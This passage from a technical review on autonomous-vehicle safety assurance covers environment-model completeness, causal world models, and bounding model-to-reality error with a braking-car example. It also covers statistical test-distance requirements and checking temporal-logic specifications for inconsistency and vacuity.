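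These percentages are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues coded the papers by hand, double-coded only a sample of 10–20%, and warn that they may have counted assumptions about sensing, perception and networks under the broad label for abstraction. They left out research on human interaction, which partly explains the low count for human behaviour. Their search terms also favoured modelling and verification over perception and deployment. Page limits may have led some papers to omit assumptions, and a car manufacturer's files could record quite different ones. The survey is a good reason to check for missing perception assumptions, but it doesn't measure how often industrial proofs lack them. Its 14 labels also make a useful checklist. If a proof has no entry under timing or faults, the team should be able to explain why.

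### Describing the operating domain

For cars, the ODD supplies many of the items. ISO 34503, the international standard for describing ODDs, groups their attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light), and dynamic elements (such as traffic). ASAM, which maintains data standards for vehicle development, defines OpenODD, a machine-readable format for these descriptions. Czarnecki considers the ODD standards a useful starting point for a hazard vocabulary but expects to need a far more detailed one.

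An ODD might permit driving in rain of up to 10 mm an hour and in fog with visibility of at least 100 metres. These limits specify when the car may operate, but not how that much rain affects tyre grip and camera range, or at what distance a particular network recognises a grey van in that fog. One environment model could give rain no effect and another could have it double the stopping distance, and both would have a "rain" variable to tick off against the ODD. The assessor therefore has to check what each attribute changes in the model.

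### Structural causal world models

*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos, Shahbeigi Roudposhti and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing these effects down in models that combine logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that people can read and machines can check. These models are based on structural causal models, which have four parts, ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩, in Judea Pearl's definition, reproduced in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026). U contains the variables whose causes lie outside the model, and V contains the variables inside it. F contains a function, or mechanism, for each variable in V that calculates it from its causes. P(U) is the probability distribution over the values of the variables in U.

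The braking car can serve as a small illustration, with made-up coefficients that don't come from Zou and colleagues:

1. Choose the outcome. Here it is the margin M, the distance at which the system detects an obstacle minus the distance the car needs to stop.
2. Name the outside variables and their probabilities. Here the only one is rainfall R, from 0 to 10 mm an hour, with probabilities from local weather records.
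3. Write a mechanism for each inside variable. Friction is μ = 0.8 − 0.04R, detection distance is D = 60 − 2R, stopping distance is s = v²/(2 × 9.81μ), and the margin is M = D − s.
4. State the safety constraint, M > 0.
5. Change one variable at a time and recalculate whatever depends on it.

At a speed v of 20 m/s the model gives these distances in metres:

| Situation | Detection distance | Stopping distance | Margin |
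|---|---|---|---|
| Dry and clear | 60.0 | 25.5 | 34.5 |
| Slippery road in clear air | 60.0 | 51.0 | 9.0 |
| Poor visibility on a dry road | 40.0 | 25.5 | 14.5 |
| Rain of 10 mm an hour | 40.0 | 51.0 | −11.0 |

A list with separate entries for friction and visibility would not reveal that a car fails when both are reduced at once. For example, a car might pass on a test track sprayed with water, where visibility is good, and in artificial mist on a dry track, but crash in real rain, which reduces both.

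The mechanisms in the causal model also separate the effect of rain from the effect of speed, which a network trained on driving records could confuse. Suppose drivers slow to 12 m/s in this rain. They then stop in about 18 metres, less than at 20 m/s on a dry road, so the network could learn to associate rain with shorter stopping distances. The causal model also yields a requirement to stay below about 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) in rain of 10 mm an hour, because the margin is positive only below that speed.

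A braking system is a closed loop, in which distance affects braking and braking affects distance. The usual structural causal model doesn't allow such cycles, so a team has to give each time step its own copy of the variables. A longer time horizon therefore gives the verifier more variables to work through.

Every arrow missing from the model is also an assumption. The example has no temperature variable, so it treats rain at 15°C and freezing rain alike. Better estimates of how often it rains wouldn't fix this. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) points out that calibrating a model's probabilities can't by itself repair a fault in its structure. A causal model does make the gap easier to find, since a reviewer can go through the causes of friction and notice that ice is missing.

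The evidence for structural causal world models consists of worked examples. Zou and colleagues use the models for hazard analysis and to derive safety requirements for autonomous driving, and describe the method as domain-independent. Worked examples can show that engineers can build such a model, but not that it catches omissions an ordinary hazard analysis would miss. A fair test would have two groups analyse the same system, with only one using the method, and compare the hazards each group identified with later incidents.

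### What to assume about other road users

A proof that a car is safe at normal speed has to assume that other road users won't do some of the things they could do, such as stepping out at any moment. The standard IEEE 2846 offers guidance on which behaviour can be excluded. The international engineering association IEEE (2022) presented the draft in slides shortly before publication. Under the draft, a safety model has to consider "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which the slides define as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

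The standard lists the quantities that need an assumed limit in a set of common scenarios. When the car follows another vehicle, the developer must assume that vehicle's maximum braking. If there is also a vehicle behind, they must assume its highest acceleration, weakest braking and longest response time. A team would need these last three figures to add traffic behind the car to the braking benchmark.

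Choosing values for the quantities is harder than naming them. The slides cite a German rule which assumes that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s², and describe this as one of only two such assumptions in regulation at the time. The working group collected published pedestrian speeds, which range from an average of 1.5 m/s at a crossing to a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running. At the benchmark's full braking, a car takes about 1.75 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. In that time, a pedestrian covers less than 3 metres at the lower speed and almost 22 metres at the higher one. A model that uses the higher speed must treat everyone within 22 metres of the car's path as a possible obstacle.

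IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice on how to choose these values, update them as a scenario unfolds and validate the choice. Its working group notes that complying with the practice does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. IEEE 2846 itself covers the movements of road users, so weather, debris and sensor faults need other sources, and according to the slides its scenarios are not exhaustive. Its car-following scenario assumes that a collision is avoidable and that no emergency manoeuvre is needed. Emergency braking is for situations where this no longer holds, so a team verifying it can reuse the limits on other vehicles' behaviour but has to define the starting states itself.

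### Bounding an endless list

Nuclear engineers faced a similarly open-ended list and dealt with it by agreeing on design basis events, which are the operating conditions, faults, accidents and natural events that a plant must withstand, each with a stated severity. For the braking car, the set might include a stationary vehicle just after a bend, friction as low as 0.3, low sun that blinds the camera for one second, and the failure of any single sensor. The verifier then has a definite task, and anyone who relies on the proof can see which conditions it covers.

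The events still have to be severe enough. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's design basis included a tsunami of about 6 metres, and the one that struck it in March 2011 was more than twice as high. A plant or a car therefore needs some provision for events beyond its design basis. An emergency braking system, for instance, should still brake when it can't avoid the collision, because a slower impact does less harm.

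Rare events also add up. Suppose a team leaves out 300 conditions because each occurs only once in ten million hours of driving. If they occur independently, a car meets one of them about every 33,000 hours. In a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive an hour a day, this happens about three times a day. An assessor should therefore ask for the combined frequency of everything the team has left out as too rare.

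### Whether completeness can be shown

A program can check completeness against a fixed list, for example by confirming that every combination of guideword and entity has a mark, or that every design basis event appears in the model. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) similarly treats a dataset's completeness as its coverage of the scenarios relevant to the safety goals. Someone has to identify those scenarios first, so a dataset can cover every scenario on the list and still miss black ice if the list omits it.

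A team can go further by bounding effects instead of listing causes. If the proof holds whenever the car can brake at more than 2 m/s², it also covers oil, wet leaves or gravel that nobody thought of, as long as the car can still brake that hard. This is the best protection against an incomplete list, but it only works for causes that act through a quantity in the model. It doesn't help if a bridge has collapsed, because the model assumes there is a road.

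Comparing two independent lists of relevant conditions can give a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Suppose one team finds 60 conditions, another finds 50, and 40 appear on both lists. The second team has found two thirds of the first team's conditions. If it has found the same share of all conditions, there are about 75 in total, and the two teams together have found 70. Biologists estimate animal populations this way. But engineers with similar training tend to overlook the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate of the total too low.

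Nobody can prove that the list of conditions is complete for an open road. Czarnecki agrees, and considers the best achievable outcome to be a methodical process for finding hazards during design and throughout operation. The team therefore has to argue that its process was thorough. An assessor can test that argument by asking which conditions the team added most recently and how it found them. If most came from incidents on the road, the analysis is still missing conditions that the team should find before an incident reveals them.

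## Measuring how far the environment model departs from reality

An environment model can include road friction and still get its effect wrong. In the braking benchmark, full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it stops from 20 m/s in 25.2 metres. A real car that manages only 5 m/s² on a wet road needs 40 metres. If a stopped vehicle is 30 metres ahead, the modelled car stops almost 5 metres short of it, while the real car hits it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). A verifier that reports this start as safe is correct only for the modelled car, so an assessor needs to know how large the model's errors can be and whether the proof allows for them.

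### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose engineers record 99 emergency stops from 20 m/s. The car stops in 25.2 metres in the 95 stops on dry road and needs 40 metres in the four on wet road. A model that predicts 25.2 metres every time has an average error of only 0.6 metres. A cruder model that predicts 41 metres every time has an average error of about 15 metres, but it is the better basis for a safety claim because the car never needs more room than it predicts. However, nobody can use the cruder model to prove that it is safe to start braking 30 metres from an obstacle, even on a dry road.

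The average hides the wet stops because there are only four of them. It also gives a stop 5 metres longer than predicted the same weight as one 5 metres shorter, although only the longer one can end in a collision with the vehicle ahead. Image similarity scores used to judge a simulated camera have the same weakness.

The measured average may also be more favourable than the true average. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, found that single-number estimates of common machine-learning metrics tend to overstate performance, and they recommend calculating probable bounds instead. But the proof requires a bound on the worst case over every state the controller can bring about, not just on the average, and a controller trained in the model may have learned to exploit the model's errors.

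### When a proof survives the model's errors

A safety proof carries over from the model to the real system if the model contains every behavior of the system, if the distance between their runs is bounded, or if the difference between their probabilities is bounded.

Containment means that every run of the real system is also a run of the model, so if no modelled run ends in a collision, no real run does either. A team can establish containment one step at a time. If the model permits the real car's next state for every current state and command, then every real run is also a modelled run, however long it lasts. For the braking car, the team could replace the single figure for full braking with a range from 5 to 7.93 m/s². The verifier could then no longer prove that starting at 30 metres is safe, and a proof at 20 m/s would require the car to start more than 40 metres away.

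This works for claims about all runs, such as "the car never hits the obstacle", but not for claims that some run exists. For example, the widened model still contains a run in which the car stops from 20 m/s in 25.2 metres, which the real car can't do on a wet road.

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this idea to systems that steer by camera. The method assumes that an opponent chooses the disturbances and perception errors at every moment, within fixed bounds. It then computes all the starting states from which the worst choices lead to failure. Because the opponent can choose any sequence of errors within the bounds, the method does not need to assume that errors are independent or cancel out over time. The case studies are an aircraft following the centreline of a taxiway and a rover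 that navigates with a neural network.

Lin and colleagues point out that the bounds can always be made wide enough to contain every perception error met in use, though wider bounds make the analysis more conservative. But any given proof assumes specific bounds, so the team still has to measure the real errors to show that those bounds are wide enough.

The bounded-distance relation allows the model to be wrong by up to a known amount. Suppose every real run has a modelled run that starts from the same state and stays within ε of it at every moment. The team enlarges the unsafe set by ε in every direction and proves that no modelled run enters the enlarged set. If a real run entered the unsafe set, the matching modelled run would be within ε of it at that moment, and therefore inside the enlarged set, which contradicts the proof.

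At 20 m/s, the wet and dry stops end 14.8 metres apart, so ε is 14.8 metres. The modelled car must therefore stop more than 14.8 metres short of the obstacle, which again requires a start more than 40 metres away. The enlarged set has to include stationary cars because, from 35 metres for example, the modelled car has already stopped when the real one hits the obstacle at 7 m/s. A team that enlarges the distance but keeps the original condition that the car is still moving will miss this collision.

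The value of ε also depends on speed and time. From 30 m/s, the same difference in braking leaves the two cars 33 metres apart, but after the first 0.05 seconds they differ by only 0.15 m/s in speed and less than 4 millimetres in position. A team that tests only one-step predictions could therefore report a nearly perfect model. Feedback can reduce such errors, because a controller that detects the obstacle closer than expected can brake harder, unless it is already braking fully. In an unstable system, feedback may not correct errors as fast as they grow. If the gap between two runs grows by 5% per step, it is about 110,000 times as large after 238 steps.

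*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes two ways to use a known distance. A team can tighten the specification by that distance, as in the braking example, or keep the specification unchanged and include the error in the model, for instance as intervals around its probabilities. If the proof then fails, the team refines the model to reduce the distance and tries again. But Abate compares a complex mathematical model with a simplified one, so the distance can be calculated from known equations. No complete equations exist for the real car, so engineers have to estimate the distance from measurements.

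For models that give probabilities, the relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the model's next-state distribution is within η of the real one at every step, from every state, then their probabilities of failure over T steps differ by at most Tη. This is because the two processes can be paired so that, at each step from a shared state, they move to different states with probability at most η. The probability that they have diverged by step T is therefore at most Tη, and one can fail without the other only if they have diverged.

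The longest run in the benchmark takes 238 steps, which is how long the modelled car needs to stop from 30 m/s without braking. With η = 0.0001, the bound is 238 × 0.0001, or about 2.4%. Even if the modelled car never crashes, the real car might therefore crash in one approach out of 42. To keep the added error below one in a million, η has to be about 4 in a billion, which is nearly impossible to confirm by measurement. Even if the only difference were an event that the model leaves out, engineers would have to record about 700 million steps without it, or nearly 10,000 hours of approaches to obstacles, to show at 95% confidence that it is rare enough. That result would also be an average over the states they visited, while η has to hold in each one.

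Total variation can also exaggerate small errors. If the model always predicts 19.60 m/s and the car always does 19.61 m/s, the distance is 1, the largest possible value. The measure suits models that spread their predictions over a range or divide the states into coarse cells, but not the benchmark's exact equations. It also counts harmless errors, such as brakes that are sometimes stronger than modelled. For braking force, a one-sided range is usually easier to measure and defend.

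### Estimating the bounds

Conformance testing compares a model with the real system by giving both the same inputs. For the braking car, engineers fit instruments that measure distance and speed independently of the car's own sensors. They drive towards a soft dummy at many speeds, on several surfaces, with new and worn brakes, and log every command. They then replay the commands in the model from the same starting states.

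To test containment, the engineers check at each step whether the measured next state lies in the range the model permits. To estimate ε, they run the model from start to finish without correction and record the largest gap. An assessor should check which of these the team did. If the team reset the model to the measured state at every step, it measured one-step errors, which are tiny even in the wet-road example.

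Short time steps make accurate measurement hard. A speed reading that is off by 0.1 m/s changes the deceleration calculated over one 0.05-second step by 2 m/s², so engineers usually make comparisons over longer periods. To allow for measurement error, they also have to check that the whole interval around a measurement lies inside the model's range, not merely that it overlaps the range.

How the engineers choose the test runs determines what they can conclude. If they draw 300 runs at random from the conditions of use and all of them stay in the model's range, then at 95% confidence at most 1% of such runs fall outside it. Alternatively, they can search for a real trace that the model can't reproduce, using an optimisation program to propose the speed, load, surface and braking pattern most likely to push the car out of the model's range. The engineers run each proposed test, and the program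 uses the result to choose the next one. Ten hard stops in a row, which heat the brakes, might reveal a loss of braking force that hundreds of random runs miss. A single trace outside the model's range disproves containment. If the search finds none, the engineers still can't put aNumerical limit on the share of runs that fall outside the range, because the tests were not a random sample.

In principle, statisticians can correct for this by weighting each result according to how common its conditions are in normal use. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to shorten road tests and finds no published study that applies such weights to test drives. A route has so many attributes, from bends to weather and traffic, that reliable weights are hard to calculate.

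System identification means estimating a model's constants from measurements. The usual method finds the single value that fits best, but a safety claim needs an error set, which contains every value consistent with the data. Suppose four stops from 20 m/s take 25, 27.5, 31 and 40 metres. The decelerations are 8.0, 7.3, 6.5 and 5.0 m/s², and their average is 6.7. Two of the four stops were longer than that average predicts. The error set runs from 5.0 to 8.0, plus an allowance for measurement error. It is valid only if constant deceleration is the right form for the equation and the engineers know the largest measurement error. Even then, it doesn't guarantee a limit for a fifth stop, which could be worse than all the others.

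Conformal prediction puts a probability on that fifth stop. It requires the stops to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the results is equally probable. The next stop is then as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the worst, so its chance of being worse than all four is at most one in five. The general procedure for a model is as follows:

1. Run n tests and calculate the model's error in each, for example the real stopping distance minus the predicted one.
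2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a bound with probability 1 − δ, take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 tests and δ = 0.05, this is the 95th.
4. The error in the next run is at most this value with probability at least 1 − δ.

The method is attractive for neural networks because it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Applied to the 99 stops from earlier, 95 of which had no error, it gives a bound of 0 metres. That bound is correct, since the model is exact for at least 95% of stops, but the car still crashes on wet roads. The 95% is an average over all the conditions in the sample, so a team that wants a bound for wet roads has to calibrate on wet roads separately. A bound that fails only once in a million runs requires at least 999,999 tests.

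Exchangeability fails if conditions change between calibration and use. A sample from summer doesn't support a bound for winter, and Li and colleagues note that a conformal monitor's confidence is unreliable after such a distribution shift. Exchangeability also fails within a single run, because a car that brakes badly at one step will probably brake badly at the next, so the team should treat each whole run as one test. A new controller needs new calibration, since it may take the car into states the old one avoided.

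Tests on hardware can reveal errors that simulation misses. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot for removing debris from orbit. Researchers wrote 20 requirements for it, including some on collision avoidance and contact force, and checked them by proof and by monitoring the system as it ran. On a physical testbed, hardware limits affected some requirements that had appeared to hold in simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation was incomplete, but the report doesn't give the size of these gaps, so a team couldn't use it to set an ε or widen a range. An assessor should ask for the logged differences and the conditions in which they arose.

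### How much driving a rare failure requires

The figure of 1% from 300 clean runs comes from the zero-failure rule, which also applies to driving distance. If failures occur independently at a constant rate A per kilometre, the probability of seeing none in τ kilometres is e^(−Aτ). The rule sets this equal to α, the accepted chance that a system which only just misses the target passes by luck:

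τ = −ln(α) / A

At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the test distance is three times the mean distance between failures. If that mean is 3.85 million km, the cars must drive about 11.5 million km without a failure.

Betschinske and colleagues take this rule from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when a camera misreads a scene. The worked example is needless braking by an emergency braking system. The system may not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate taken from traffic statistics.

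Other benchmarks give very different distances. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) used crash data from human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) used official German figures for 2019, which recorded 19,980 severe or fatal accidents in 252.8 billion km of motorway driving.

| Event | Mean distance between events | Distance without an event for 95% confidence |
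|---|---|---|
| Any crash mainly caused by the driver, San Francisco | 50,000 km | 149,000 km |
| Such a crash with a meaningful risk of injury, San Francisco | 274,000 km | 820,000 km |
| Severe or fatal accident, German motorways | 12.7 million km | 37.9 million km |

A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 500 km a day would need about two years to cover the distance in the last row. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* puts the distance for injuries and deaths at hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

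The 95% means that a system no better than the target would pass at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Even a system that fails ten times less often than the target has about a one in four chance of a failure during the test. If it does fail, the team can't simply drive further, because each extension gives a bad system another chance to pass. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. Its example uses 67%, which by the formula requires only 1.1 times the mean distance.

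A version of the rule that tolerates some failures avoids the restart, but its result depends more on how people classify events. Jäger and colleagues studied 1.24 million miles driven by driverless Waymo cars in San Francisco. They judged the car to be at fault in five crashes, and in one variant of their analysis, two of these carried a meaningful risk of injury. Their formula requires about 1.07 million miles for two such crashes, so the fleet passes. If they had classified a third crash the same way, the fleet would have needed about 1.32 million miles and would not have passed. They based these judgements on crash reports that often lacked basic facts such as speed.

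All these figures assume that the system and its use stay the same. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, stresses this assumption and traces the argument to a 1993 paper he wrote with Bev Littlewood. Retraining a learned component breaks the assumption, so the kilometres driven before retraining no longer count in full.

The sampling problem remains even with formal proof, because it also affects road tests of the environment model. If the model is wrong only in a condition that cars meet once in 10 million km, engineers have to drive about 30 million km for a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) puts the probability of a crash in any one time step between one in a million and one in a billion, and concludes that even extremely large datasets give noisy estimates. At one in a billion, a dataset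 of a billion steps has a 37% chance of containing no crashes.

### Extrapolating from near misses

One reply is that near misses are far more common than crashes and carry information about them. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest or smallest values in a sample, offers a way to use them. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies it to time to collision, the time left before two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course or speed. The method puts a minus sign in front of each value so that larger means more dangerous, and keeps only the values above a threshold u. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution to these near misses, which gives the probability that one exceeds the threshold by more than y:

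P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ describes how spread out the near misses are, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. A crash corresponds to a time to collision of zero, so the analyst takes the probability at zero and multiplies it by the rate of near misses.

The result can depend heavily on ξ. In a made-up case with a threshold of 1.5 seconds, a scale of 0.15 seconds and 100 near misses in 100,000 km, the estimate is one crash in 22 million km if ξ is 0, where the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and one in about a million km if ξ is 0.1. If ξ is −0.1, the tail ends exactly at a time to collision of zero, so the estimated probability of a crash is zero. With only 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, which is too large to tell these cases apart. This uncertainty shows up in a confidence interval but not in a single estimate.

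Field data give the method some support. Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, in *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, compared the method's estimates from a 250,000 km field test with crash statistics for rear-end collisions and found them reasonable. Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026), in *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, used data from Volvo cars to estimate the mean time between failures with confidence intervals, and included a systematic way to choose the threshold. Rear-end collisions are common enough for estimates to be compared with crash statistics, but no such statistics exist for the rare failures of a new perception network.

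The choice of danger measure also significantly affects the conclusions, as Åsljung and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation*. Wu and colleagues use the brake threat number, normally the deceleration needed to avoid a collision divided by the deceleration available. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres from an obstacle, needs to brake at 6.7 m/s² to avoid hitting it. If the analyst assumes that 7.93 m/s² is available, the brake threat number is 0.84 and the event is a near miss. With the 5 m/s² available on the wet road, the number is 1.33 and braking can't prevent the crash. An error in the environment model can therefore reappear in the statistics meant to check it.

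The main assumption of extreme value theory is that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for a driver who brakes a little late, but less so for a network that fails to recognise a grey van, because the car may go from normal driving to a collision without any near misses first. The source of the measurements can conceal this kind of failure. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how Anis and colleagues used perception data from autonomous vehicles to estimate crash risk on six urban road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A perception system that misses an object also records no near miss with it. Near misses from a traffic simulation have a different limitation, because they are used to estimate how often the simulated cars crash rather than real ones.

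### Using the structure of the system

Teams can also divide the rate of a rare failure into parts that are easier to measure. For example, the rate at which a car hits stationary objects is the rate at which it encounters them in its path multiplied by the probability that it hits the object in such an encounter. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets up this kind of problem for a car that drives at constant speed on a straight road and has to stop for occasional objects.

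Suppose the target is at most one collision in 3.85 million km, and a car meets a stationary obstacle every 10,000 km. The car can then fail in at most one encounter in 385. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,150 encounters on a test track without a failure, or 11.5 million km on the road without a collision. The encounter rate is also an estimate, and the two chances of error add up. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the combined result has at least 95%, and the track test grows to about 1,420 encounters. The calculation is valid only if the track tests reproduce the real mix of obstacles, light and weather, so repeated stops in front of the same dummy at noon would not be enough.

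The team can take into account that most needless braking does no harm. If a vehicle follows closely in one case out of ten, and its driver fails to cope in half of those, the system can brake needlessly 20 times as often for the same number of rear-end collisions. The required test distance also falls by a factor of 20. This reduction depends entirely on the two fractions and adds no evidence about the braking system. Betschinske and colleagues note that such fractions often lack confidence levels and may depend on the system itself.

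In theory, redundant sensors reduce the testing needed even more. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle once in a million. A team could support each sensor's rate with a few thousand tests. But if the radar also misses 5% of the obstacles that the camera misses, the joint rate is one in 20,000, or 50 times higher. Heavy rain or a labelling mistake in the training data of both networks could cause such shared failures. A team can show that they are rare only by testing both sensors together.

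When certifying aircraft, regulators also rely on prior confidence, based on how engineers develop the software, that it contains few or no critical faults. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours by testing alone would take about 115,000 years. Bayesian statistics can combine prior confidence with test results, but the starting assumption, or prior, then needs its own evidence. Even two standard priors for expressing no prior knowledge give different answers. The target of 3.85 million km takes 11.5 million km of testing with a flat prior and 7.4 million with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to very low failure rates.

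Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until an accepted method exists for including experience with earlier systems. They warn that even small software changes can shift a system's behaviour. A team that counts experience with an earlier version of a neural network as evidence for a retrained version should therefore have to show that the retrained version fails in the same situations and no others.

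## Checking the specification for logical defects and against the hazards

An accurate environment model doesn't help if the verifier checks the wrong formula. Software can find many faults in a formula, often before anyone runs the verifier on the real controller. An assessor should look for these faults first, because there is little point in discussing a rule with drivers if it contradicts another rule. Only people can settle whether the formula expresses what they want.

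### Turning the braking rule into a formula

The benchmark has one requirement. Cai and colleagues put it in words: the car comes to a stop before colliding, meaning that the distance never reaches zero before the speed does. To give this to a verifier, an engineer can write it in linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced to program verification in 1977. LTL describes runs, or sequences of states. It starts from statements about a single state, such as d > 0, joins them with "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬) and "implies" (→), and adds operators for time:

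- G p ("globally"): p holds now and at every later step.
- F p ("finally"): p holds now or at some later step.
- X p ("next"): p holds at the next step.
- p U q ("until"): q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before it.
- p W q ("weak until"): the same, except that q may never happen, in which case p has to hold forever.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits. For example, F[0,12] (v ≤ 0) means that the car stops within 12 seconds.

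The requirement in words allows more than one translation. "Comes to a stop before colliding" suggests (d > 0) U (v ≤ 0). "Never reaches zero before the speed does" suggests the weak version, (d > 0) W (v ≤ 0), which also permits a car that never stops. Akinwande and colleagues define a set of unsafe states, d ≤ 0, and a set of goal states, v ≤ 0. The car must never enter the unsafe set and must at some point reach the goal, which amounts to G (d > 0) ∧ F (v ≤ 0). These formulas give different verdicts on some runs:

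| Run | (d > 0) U (v ≤ 0) | (d > 0) W (v ≤ 0) | G (d > 0) ∧ F (v ≤ 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car stops 2 metres short and stays there | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The car stops 2 metres short, then rolls into the obstacle | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| The car slows forever, but never stops or arrives | Fail | Pass | Fail |

For a real car, the formula with G is the best of these, because a car that stops and then rolls into the obstacle has failed. The choice hardly matters in the benchmark, because the equations make the modelled car decelerate by at least 2.53 m/s² at every step, even at a standstill, so after stopping it would reverse away from the obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues' tool ends its analysis at the first step where the car has certainly stopped. The three formulas can disagree only about a car that reaches the obstacle in the same step in which it stops, and in that step it moves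 at most 2 centimetres. But if a team copied the "until" formula into a better model, in which the driver can release the brakes, its specification would allow the car to stop and then roll into the obstacle.

Mistakes of this kind are common even among trained people. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) describes a multi-year study of how people misunderstand LTL, and points out that a tool will apply a misunderstood property without warning. According to the summary of the findings by Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) in *STL*, students and researchers who knew LTL misread "finally" and "until", and left out G and F or added them by accident. They made many of these mistakes when translating English into LTL, but tended to do well when translating LTL into English. An easy first check is therefore to show the formula to someone who hasn't seen the English sentence and ask them what the formula means.

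### Consistency

To check whether rules are consistent, a program called a solver searches for a run that satisfies all of them. If there isn't one, many solvers can name a small group of rules that conflict. It isn't enough to check the rules in pairs, as this example shows:

- The car stops before the obstacle.
- The car never brakes harder than 3 m/s².
- The car doesn't brake until it is within two seconds of the obstacle at its current speed.

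Any two of these rules are compatible, but a car can obey all three only at speeds up to 12 m/s (43 km/h). At v m/s, the rules leave the car 2v metres in which to stop, but gentle braking needs v²/6 metres, which is more than 2v when v is above 12.

A solver could still report that the rules are consistent, because it only has to find one run that satisfies them, and a run with a slow car does. An assessor should therefore repeat the check from several fixed starting states, including the extremes. With a starting speed of 20 m/s, the conflict appears.

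The benchmark is slightly inconsistent because its starting range includes a distance of zero, which already counts as a collision. No run from there can satisfy the rule. This does no harm as long as the researchers divide the range into cells and give a verdict on each, but a single claim that the rule holds across the whole range would be false.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

Inconsistent rules make a proof impossible, but inconsistent assumptions about the environment are more dangerous because they make a proof trivial. A verifier usually proves an implication, A → R, meaning that the rule R holds if the environment satisfies the assumptions A. If no run satisfies A, the implication is true for any R.

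Suppose one engineer assumes that the camera can see every obstacle from 60 metres away, and a colleague later adds fog that limits visibility to 50 metres in every run. Both assumptions look reasonable, but no run satisfies both, so the verifier will prove that the car stops in time and would also prove that it never stops in time.

Two simple tests can show whether the assumptions contradict each other. The assessor can have the verifier try to prove something absurd under them, such as that 1 equals 2. If the proof succeeds, the assumptions are contradictory. Or she can have it produce a run that satisfies all the assumptions, and inspect that run. The second test takes slightly more effort but may also reveal that the assumptions permit only strange runs.

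A less obvious defect arises when the environment can satisfy an assumption at first, but the controller can make this impossible. Suppose a team assumes that the vehicle behind always stays at least 10 metres away, and the model limits that vehicle's braking to 5 m/s². If the controlled car brakes at 7.93 m/s², the vehicle behind may be unable to keep its distance. The analysis then excludes the run because it breaks the assumption, so a controller that brakes dangerously hard can pass. To find such cases, the team should check that the environment can satisfy every assumption whatever the controller does.

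### Vacuity

"Every request is eventually followed by a grant", or G (request → F grant), holds in a system where nobody ever makes a request. The benchmark would satisfy "if the speed sensor fails, the car brakes" in the same way, because its speed sensor never fails. Ilan Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient way to detect such vacuous results for a restricted class of formulas, and Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi extended it to more expressive logics. The basic test has three steps:

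1. Verify the rule as it stands.
2. Choose a part of the rule and replace it with the value that makes the rule hardest to satisfy. This is "false" if the part helps the rule to hold and "true" if it hinders it.
3. Verify the changed rule. If it still passes, the part played no role in the original result.

For the sensor rule, G (fault → brake), the engineer replaces "brake" with "false". The new rule, G (fault → false), means that a fault never occurs. This rule also passes, so the original proof provides no evidence about the brakes.

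*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) shows that, for a broad class of formulas, this test is in the same complexity class as verification itself. But verifying a system with neural networks even once takes a lot of computation. Akinwande and colleagues needed 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time for the greyscale benchmark, and few teams would repeat that for each part of each rule. Simulating the system until a run triggers the rule takes less computation. One such run proves that the situation can arise, so the team needs the verifier only for rules that no simulation has triggered.

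Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuity found in real projects as a problem, and that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. The paper focuses on temporal antecedent failure, which broadly means that the situation described in the "if" part of a rule never occurs.

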